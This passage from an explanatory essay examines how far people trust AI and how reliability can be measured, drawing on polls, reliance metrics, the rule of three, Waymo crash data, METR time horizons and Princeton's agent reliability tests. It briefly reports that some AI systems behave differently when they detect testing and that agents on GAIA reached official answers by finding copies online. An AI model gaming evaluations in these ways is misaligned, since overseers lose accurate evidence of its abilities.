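People in some countries may also be more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, but this doesn't seem to fully explain their optimism about AI. In Ipsos's survey, excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, yet fewer than half of respondents there said it made them nervous. If they were simply agreeing with each statement, about as many should have said they were nervous as said they were excited.

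Trust in public institutions probably matters as well. In the same survey, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States. A person who expects the government to catch bad products has less reason to worry about any particular one. These surveys didn't measure whether governments actually catch them.

### More use without more trust

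Americans are using AI more but trust it about as little as before. In Quinnipiac University's March poll (2026), 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%, a change well within the margin of error. Other polls also show use rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked people how often they use AI "for personal activities in your everyday life". Between April and November 2025, the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reported in August 2026 that 24% of Americans use AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn.

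If 51% of adults use AI for research and only 21% trust its information most of the time, at least 30% use it without that level of trust. Chetan Jaiswal, another computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called this difference between use and trust a "contradiction", but someone who thinks AI is right only some of the time can use it to find ideas without contradicting herself, provided she checks the ones that matter.

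The tasks people choose fit this explanation. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 Americans in early April, 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question and only 20% said they wouldn't consider it. For health advice, 30% had used it and 42% wouldn't consider it. People seem to be more reluctant when mistakes cost more. (Quinnipiac, polling two weeks earlier, found that only 20% had used AI for "medical advice", perhaps because "health advice" also covers a question about stretching.)

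Pressure at work could also raise use without raising trust. An employee whose manager expects her to draft reports with a chatbot will use it whether or not she trusts it. According to NORC, daily use of AI for work rose from 15% to 23% over the same seven months.

Average trust could also have stayed the same if regular users came to trust AI more while many sceptics tried it for the first time, or if some people lost trust as others gained it. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each year, so its polls can't show whether either happened. Researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly to find out.

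Bad news about AI reached people in one sense, since the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between Quinnipiac's two polls. Yet their trust in the information AI gives them hardly changed. Respondents apparently distinguish between whether AI is accurate and whether it is good for them, which makes it less convincing that bad news cancelled out their good experiences with AI.

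It is also unclear whether using AI makes people like it. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 34% of daily users in Britain had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 76% of people who never use AI. The article treats exposure as the likely cause of the difference. But among people who had used AI and stopped, 69% had an unfavourable opinion. We would expect this pattern if disappointed users tended to quit, even if using AI changed nobody's mind. In the United States, YouGov polled 1,287 adults in December 2025 and concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust, especially where personal data, money or health were involved.

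### Trust questionnaires and distrust

Experimenters usually want to ask more than one question about trust, because a misread word or a passing mood can easily distort a single answer. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) introduced the most common questionnaire. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as that the system is dependable, and five are unfavourable, such as that it is deceptive. Researchers often reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all twelve into one score.

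The average makes sense if distrust is just low trust, as Jian and colleagues concluded, but less sense if a person can have a good deal of both. Suppose one user finds a chatbot dependable on common drugs but suspects that it pushes a sponsor's products, and rates every statement 5. Her favourable ratings stay at 5 and her unfavourable ones are reversed to 3, so she scores about 4.2. Another user has no opinion, rates everything 4, and scores 4.0. The researcher would see nearly the same moderate trust in both, though the first user has definite reasons to rely on the chatbot for some things and avoid it for others.

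Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), along with a newer one that Hoffman and colleagues designed for AI. Their 1,485 participants watched interactions with a chatbot or a self-driving car that was either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The researchers then looked at which ratings rose and fell together, since ratings of statements that measure the same attitude should. They found support for the newer questionnaire and room to improve the older one, and concluded that trust and distrust are distinct and can coexist.

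This result may partly reflect how the statements are worded. The unfavourable ones are all worded negatively, and people who read quickly or tend to agree with things will answer them in similar ways. An event that changed one attitude but not the other would be better evidence that the two are distinct. For example, if users learned that a chatbot's maker takes money from drug companies, and then rated the chatbot more deceptive but no less dependable, wording would be hard to use as an explanation. For now it seems sensible to report the two scores separately, which takes no extra effort and shows when a user has both attitudes.

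Validation of this kind can show that a questionnaire measures trust and that people who saw a better system gave higher ratings, but not what rating a given system deserves. Participants who watch someone else's ride in a self-driving car also have nothing at stake, so by Jacovi and colleagues' definition it's doubtful that they are trusting the car at all.

### Measuring what people do

Behavioural measures don't depend on what people mean by "trust". An experimenter can measure how often participants follow a system's advice, how far they move their own estimates towards it, or how often they check it. The results sometimes differ from what people report. For example, people said they trusted moral advice less when it came from AI, but they followed it about as much. However, these methods measure reliance rather than trust, and someone may follow advice because she is tired or has run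 out of time.

A plain count of how often people follow advice also treats good and bad advice alike. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording each person's answer before and after she sees the AI's. Only two kinds of case count. In one, she is wrong at first and the AI is right, so she ought to switch. In the other, she is right at first and the AI is wrong, so she ought to hold firm. Each kind gets its own rate:

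- Relative AI reliance is the number of times she switches to the AI's correct answer, divided by the number of cases in which she was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times she keeps her own correct answer, divided by the number of cases in which she was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose a nurse, Anna, answers yes-or-no questions about whether two drugs are safe together, and a chatbot disagrees with her first answer on 60 of them. The chatbot is right on 40 of these, and she switches to its answer on 30, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%. She is right on the other 20 and keeps her answer on 8, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%. She is fairly good at accepting correct advice but poor at rejecting wrong advice.

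Now suppose that two colleagues, Ben and Carla, face the same 60 disagreements. All three nurses switch to the chatbot's answer 42 times.

| | Switches when the chatbot is right (of 40) | Holds firm when it is wrong (of 20) | Total switches | Final answers right (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 (75%) | 8 (40%) | 42 | 38 |
| Ben | 40 (100%) | 18 (90%) | 42 | 58 |
| Carla | 22 (55%) | 0 (0%) | 42 | 22 |

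Ben can tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones nearly every time, while Carla did worse than chance. An experimenter who counted only switches would miss this difference and conclude that all three rely on the chatbot equally.

Anna's judgement got her 38 right answers, more than the 34 she could have expected if she had switched in 42 cases picked at random. But she would have got 40 if she had accepted the chatbot's answer every time. Blind acceptance works less well with a worse chatbot. If the chatbot had been right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements, accepting every answer would have given her 20 right answers, while the same two rates would have given her 15 + 16 = 31. The rates measure how well she sorts good advice from bad, but how much that helps her depends on how good the advice is.

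The method requires somebody to know the correct answers, which is easier with exam questions than with advice about a divorce. Participants also have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, which may make them more stubborn and differs from ordinary use, since most people ask a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. And the two rates leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong. Those can be the most dangerous, because a nurse whose chatbot agrees with her has no obvious reason to look further.

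### Why high scores and heavy use prove little

A trust score describes the person who gives it, but whether that trust is well placed also depends on the system. Quinnipiac's poll alone can't show whether Americans trust AI too little. Most of them would be underestimating AI if it were right about 95% of the things people ask it, but "only some of the time" would be a fair answer if it were right about half. The Hill's *Many Americans share mistrust of artificial intelligence* reports that the pollsters found a similar result in April 2025 "reassuring" because it suggested caution. Companies that see low trust as a problem to solve assume that their products deserve more, and they need evidence about the products to support that.

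The same goes for high trust in other countries. If a chatbot is equally accurate in Mumbai and Chicago, and people in both cities ask it the same questions, the chatbot can't be the reason they rate its accuracy differently. At least one group must be misjudging it, but the survey doesn't show which. It also can't show whether anyone's trust is earned, since that depends on what people would think if the system were worse.

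Frequent use is no better as evidence of trust. In the Melbourne survey, roughly 85% to 90% of Indian employees said their organisations support AI with a strategy, training and rules for its use, so many of them may use it because their employers encourage them to. Frequency also doesn't show how much people rely on the answers. A man who asks a chatbot about drugs once a year and takes the tablets it recommends is far more vulnerable to its mistakes than a nurse who asks it twenty times a day and looks up every answer in a reference book.

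## How much evidence of reliability is enough?

A chatbot that answers correctly 97% of the time is reliable enough to follow on some questions but not on others, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. The rarer its mistakes have to be, the more tests it takes to show that they are that rare.

### When reliance pays

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with a headache that a tablet is safe to take with her other medicine. If the chatbot is right and she takes the tablet, she gains an evening without pain, which has some value G. If it is wrong, she suffers a loss L. If she leaves the tablet in the box, she neither gains nor loses anything. Let p be the chance that the chatbot is right. On average, taking the tablet is worth

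p × G − (1 − p) × L

and this is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose G is 1. If a wrong answer would make her sick for a few days, a loss of perhaps 20, she should take the tablet only if the chance of a right answer is above 20/21, or 95.2%. If a wrong answer could cause serious bleeding, a loss of perhaps 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The first threshold allows one mistake in 21 answers and the second only one in 1,001.

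Someone who thinks no number of pain-free evenings can make up for a serious bleed could never take a tablet on anyone's advice, because pharmacists make mistakes too.

The threshold also depends on what else she could do. Suppose she could ring a night line, and that, allowing for the wait and trouble, this would be worth half as much to her as a quick right answer. Relying on the chatbot would then have to be worth more than 0.5, which raises the first threshold from 95.2% to 20.5/21, or 97.6%. A chatbot can therefore be too unreliable for her but reliable enough for someone with nobody else to ask.

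Checking lowers the threshold. If she reads the leaflet before taking the tablet, and the leaflet would reveal three out of four wrong answers, the average loss from a wrong answer falls from 20 to 5, and 83.3% reliability is enough. Where people can't easily check, they need much higher reliability. METR (2026), a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or higher, because failures are damaging and hard to spot. In the formula, 98% corresponds to a loss 49 times the gain.

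### Estimating the chance from a record

Nobody knows p exactly, so people have to estimate it from the system's past performance. Suppose a pharmacist asks the chatbot 100 questions and it gets 98 right. The obvious estimate is the share of correct answers, 98%, but that method would give 100% to a chatbot that had been asked only one question and got it right.

Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior, a statement of how likely each success rate seemed before the first test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, after s successes and f failures, the chance that the next answer is right is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), as if the record contained one extra success and one extra failure. For the pharmacist's record this is 99/102, or 97.1%, which is high enough when the loss is 20 but not when it is 1,000.

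The choice of prior matters when the record is short. A sceptic might start as if the chatbot had already got five questions right and five wrong. Her estimate after the same 100 questions is 103/110, or 93.6%, which is below both thresholds. If the record were instead 980 correct answers out of 1,000, the estimates would nearly agree, at 97.9% with the uniform prior and 97.5% with the sceptic's.

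The 97.1% figure is also an average over many possible true rates consistent with the record. With the uniform prior, there is about a 14% chance that the chatbot's true rate is below 95.2%. One woman deciding about one tablet tonight needs only the average. But a hospital that plans to offer the chatbot to thousands of patients has time to test it further, and a 14% chance of doing them more harm than good is a good reason to do so.

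The record also has to consist of answers like the one she is about to act on. The chatbot told her the tablet was safe. Suppose it said "safe" in only 20 of the 100 tests, and both of its mistakes were among those 20. Its record on "safe" answers is then 18 right and 2 wrong, which gives 19/22, or 86.4%. She shouldn't take the tablet, even though the chatbot's overall score is 98%.

### The rule of three

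Sometimes people need an upper limit on the failure rate as well as a best estimate. If a system fails at a rate q and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls as q rises. People usually rule out any q that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the q for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

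A user who has checked thirty answers and found no mistakes can estimate, with the uniform prior, that the next one has a 31/32, or 96.9%, chance of being right. But the rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/30, or 10%, so she can't rule out a chatbot that is wrong nearly one time in ten. For a loss of 20, the estimate passes the threshold after 20 clean answers, while ruling out a chatbot below the threshold takes about 60. For a loss of 1,000, the numbers are 1,000 and about 3,000. With the extra testing, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

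Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A pharmacist who checked one answer a minute would need 500 hours to get through that many. If she found one mistake, she would need to check about 47,000 answers in all, with no second mistake, to reach the same conclusion.

Good systems can easily fail such a test. A chatbot that is wrong once in 20,000 answers is twice as good as it needs to be, yet it has only a 22% chance of giving 30,000 right answers in a row. Bad systems can also pass: if twenty companies each test a chatbot that is wrong once in 10,000 answers, on average one company's chatbot will pass, and that company can truthfully advertise the result.

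### The record of driverless cars

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a figure from their work of 275 million miles without a death. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three gives the same figure, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Some demonstrations would need hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't prove the cars safe before their release.

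Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven most of its miles as a taxi service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
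|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

The evidence on deaths is weaker, although 271.3 million miles is very close to 275 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national average, about three people would have died over that distance. With so few deaths expected, even a record of none is only just enough to show that a system is no worse than average, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

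The results for single cities need the same caution. Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, because its cars had none in either city, but only the Los Angeles result is strong evidence by itself. In Atlanta the cars had driven 8.6 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles they had driven 67.1 million miles, so the limit is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

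Waymo produced all these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, over about 50 million miles, which is almost exactly Waymo's own result. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The institute still had to use mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies publish none, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

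Human crash rates are uncertain too, because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Other critics think the comparison is too easy. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. This comparison accounts for old cars but not drunk drivers, and a sober, careful driver can't infer from any of these figures that she would be safer in a Waymo.

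The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, in cities with hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Zipper's January article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), still seems right about deaths, but its doubt is hard to maintain about injuries on the streets where these cars drive. In September Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is an estimate of human crashes minus Waymo's own count, assuming one injured person per crash, so it is less certain than it sounds.

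### Why a good record can mislead

All of this arithmetic assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A test can break that assumption from the start by containing the wrong mixture of cases. Suppose the pharmacist's 100 questions included 90 easy ones, all of which the chatbot got right, and 10 hard ones, of which it got 8. A patient with several illnesses might ask hard questions half the time. The chatbot would then be right about 90% of the time for her, and not 98%. More questions in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without making it any more relevant to her. (Some AI systems also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.)

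Conditions can also change after a test. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) insist that a claim about reliability holds only for a stated system under stated conditions. If a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the old evidence may no longer apply. The paper describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, misleading a technician even though no component appears to have failed.

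Millions of miles on city streets are no guide to what a self-driving car will do outside the conditions it was tested in. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it wasn't qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

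From this description, nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would be left out of the company's comparison, which includes only crashes in which something hits the car. Waymo does this to match police records, which don't count untouched cars driven by people either. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, they may cause more crashes between other vehicles, and the comparison wouldn't show it. Understanding AI's reporters did find that other people caused most of the serious crashes. Of the 78 they examined from August 2025 to March 2026, 48 involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind.

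Software updates create a similar difficulty. Koopman thinks Waymo needs about 300 million death-free miles, and he argues that even those would be enough only if no update introduced a new defect. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separate records would be too short to support conclusions. If one version had driven 20 million miles without a death, then by the rule of three its true death rate could still be as high as 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human average. Waymo relies on other tests to approve each new version, so a passenger today is trusting those tests as much as the 271 million miles.

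The rule of three also needs independent trials. Suppose a company's chatbot makes no mistakes on 30,000 test questions, but the company wrote them by rephrasing each of 300 basic questions a hundred times. If the chatbot either understands a basic question or doesn't, the company has run only 300 independent trials, and can rule out a failure rate above 1%, but not one above 1 in 10,000. Checking answers with a second chatbot also helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Two chatbots that are each wrong 1% of the time would both be wrong on one question in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both are wrong on one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

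Clustered failures also make trends look more certain than they are. Pan and colleagues examined how often human test drivers had to take over from self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which suggests a weak improvement. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. When they allowed for this, the standard error rose to 1.6 points, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

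Finally, a record may be too short to contain the worst failures. Suppose 99 out of 100 of a chatbot's mistakes each cause a loss of 5, but one in 100 causes a loss of 10,000. The pharmacist who sees two mild mistakes in 100 answers would estimate the average loss at 5 and the threshold at 83.3%. The true average loss is about 105, which raises the threshold to 99.1%. At one mistake per 50 answers, she would have to check about 5,000 answers to expect to see one disastrous mistake. Pan and colleagues think this pattern is common among AI agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

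### Success half the time and success 80% of the time

AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, show how much depends on the success rate one asks for. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the 50% time horizon. METR first times skilled professionals on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them much faster than people do.

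Horizons at 80% success are far shorter. The figures below are for two of Anthropic's models. The first pair comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the second from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to which METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
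|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

If nobody checks the work, the formula for reliance implies that following an agent that succeeds half the time is worthwhile only if a failure does less harm than a success does good. At an 80% success rate, a failure can do up to four times as much harm as a success does good. Programmers can often check code by running it, so an agent that succeeds half the time may still save them hours. Users also benefit from knowing which tasks an agent can do reliably. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and varied from run to run on the rest. A user who could recognise the tasks at which it always succeeded could rely on it for those.

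Many decisions need far more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two figures gives 95.2% reliability on tasks of about two minutes and 99.9% on tasks of about an eighth of a second. The second result is absurd, which shows that the curve can't be extended so far beyond the data. METR publishes no 99% horizon for this reason. It estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of length. The rule of three requires the same number of trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, or even a perfect agent would appear to fail too often.

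The published figures are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The best agents now complete so many of the hardest tasks that METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR derives both the 50% and 80% horizons from one simple curve, so an agent that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

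Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. Both can be right. If horizons keep doubling every seven months, an agent's 80% horizon will take nearly a year and a half to grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to 16 hours, or less if growth has recently sped up. That forecast is useful for planning, but someone deciding today whether to hand over a 16-hour job still faces an agent that may fail half the time.

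METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists features that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The horizons can be much shorter in other fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to read a computer screen.

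Newer evidence from inside AI companies supports this. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real tasks have vague goals and depend on other people's work, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's. But they are closer to what most users would hand over, and even 3 hours 6 minutes may be too generous for such tasks.

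## Does the system behave the same way each time?

A system's past answers help predict its next one only if it still behaves the same way. If a pharmacist finds that 98 of 100 answers from a chatbot are right, and the company then replaces the model overnight, her record applies only to the old model. Even if the model stays the same, her customers will word their questions differently and may get different answers.

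A system's record can be useful even if its answers vary, as long as the chance of each kind of answer stays the same. Anyone who knows that a die is fair can predict roughly how many sixes will come up in a thousand throws, but not what the next throw will be. Similarly, stable chances make a system's average performance predictable, but they aren't enough to predict a single answer, which is what matters to a patient with one question about a tablet.

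### Repeats, rewordings, users and versions

The same person can ask the same question twice and get two different answers. A language model writes text one fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next fragment. The chatbot then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If users ask whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, and the model assigns a 90% probability to "no" and 10% to "yes", about one user in ten will get the dangerous answer.

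Developers can make this rarer by lowering a setting called the temperature, T. The chatbot raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, the 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and rescaling makes the chance of "yes" about 1.2%. At zero, the chatbot always picks the most likely fragment.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it, and still saw AI agents succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two candidates for the next fragment of text are almost tied, the rounding can decide between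 them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

Rewording a request can also change the answer. A person would read "I want to cancel my subscription" and "please end my plan" as the same request, but they are different inputs to a model, which may have learned to respond to them differently.

Two users can type identical words and still get different answers, because the chatbot may also be working from text they don't see, such as a company's instructions or notes on earlier conversations. Random sampling can produce the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot for businesses that gave ten journalists different wrong answers to one question. None of the ten could have discovered this alone. (Whether such differences follow race or sex is a question about fairness.)

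A product can change while its name and web page stay the same. The company may retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a different database, and users often find out only when something they relied on stops working.

### Two systems that both score 80%

An average success rate can hide how consistently a system behaves. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on its routine tasks. System A always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%. System B has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task.

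| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| Right five times in a row | 80% | 0.8⁵ = 33% |
| Right at least once in five attempts | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% |

Researchers call the second row pass^5 and the third pass@5. A company that advertised only pass@5 could make System B look almost perfect, but a hospital using it to run each task once a day would see two in three tasks fail at least once in a five-day working week.

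System A is usually easier to trust appropriately. After a few weeks, a nurse may notice that it fails on doses for children, do those herself, and safely leave the rest to it. With System B, she has to check everything or accept a mistake one time in five. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about dividing work between people and agents.

This only works if the nurse can recognise the tasks that System A fails. If they have nothing visible in common, any new task has an 80% chance of success with either system, and she has to discover System A's failures one at a time. With System B, she could ask a yes-or-no question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right 94% of the time. If the answers differed, she would also know that something was wrong. When System A is wrong, it would give the same answer all five times, and she might take that for confirmation.

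### Running agents five times

Real agents fall somewhere between System A and System B. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University released their first results, for 14 models, in February 2026. Their later version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

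Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Every agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed details such as date formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

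The framework comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers judge a system by more than its average performance. It has four dimensions and twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing under the same conditions? | Whether it succeeds, which actions it takes, their order, and the time and money it uses |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change a little? | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and rewordings, each relative to normal accuracy |
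| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines them |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reported 70% confidence on every task and succeeded at 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which results to check.

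The researchers measure outcome consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of an agent's five runs that succeeded, and averaging the results over all tasks. Five identical results score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. System A scores 1 and System B scores 0.49 on average.

The February version of *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Four readers pointed out that its formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task without five identical results. Those percentages are therefore the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded every time or failed every time. With the corrected formula, the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87.

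### Did reliability rise with capability?

Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

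Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, but their outcomes were only slightly more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well but reworded prompts less well. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the worst-affected agent lost about a third of its accuracy when prompts were reworded.

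Two OpenAI models show the pattern on the airline tasks, based on figures from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 87% | 100% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The small gain in consistency may not be real. The formula gives higher scores to agents whose success rate is far from 50%, so an agent like System B, with the same chance of success on every task, would have gone from 0.23 to 0.48 only by becoming this much more accurate. With only 26 tasks, a difference of 0.03 could also be chance. The gain in discrimination is more useful to an airline, which can send the bookings the agent is least sure about to a human.

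I don't think the comparison between accuracy and reliability shows as much as the headline suggests, because the two scales differ. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room to improve. Rabanser and colleagues concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, and that extending their trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect this, since they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

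They also consider whether high accuracy could make a separate test of reliability unnecessary. An agent that never fails is consistent, but for agents acting alone where mistakes are serious, they think accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that.

The results have other limits. Each set of tasks used a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might change the scores. Many chatbots run at temperatures above zero, so they may be less consistent than these agents. When the researchers audited the GAIA tests, they found that agents could reach the official answers, in many cases by opening copies online. An agent that looks up the answer every time is very consistent, but its record doesn't show how it would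 perform on a task whose answer isn't online. The researchers blocked the routes they found before producing the current figures.

### Moral advice that depends on the asking

Most people ask a chatbot a question once, so they never see that it might have answered differently. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

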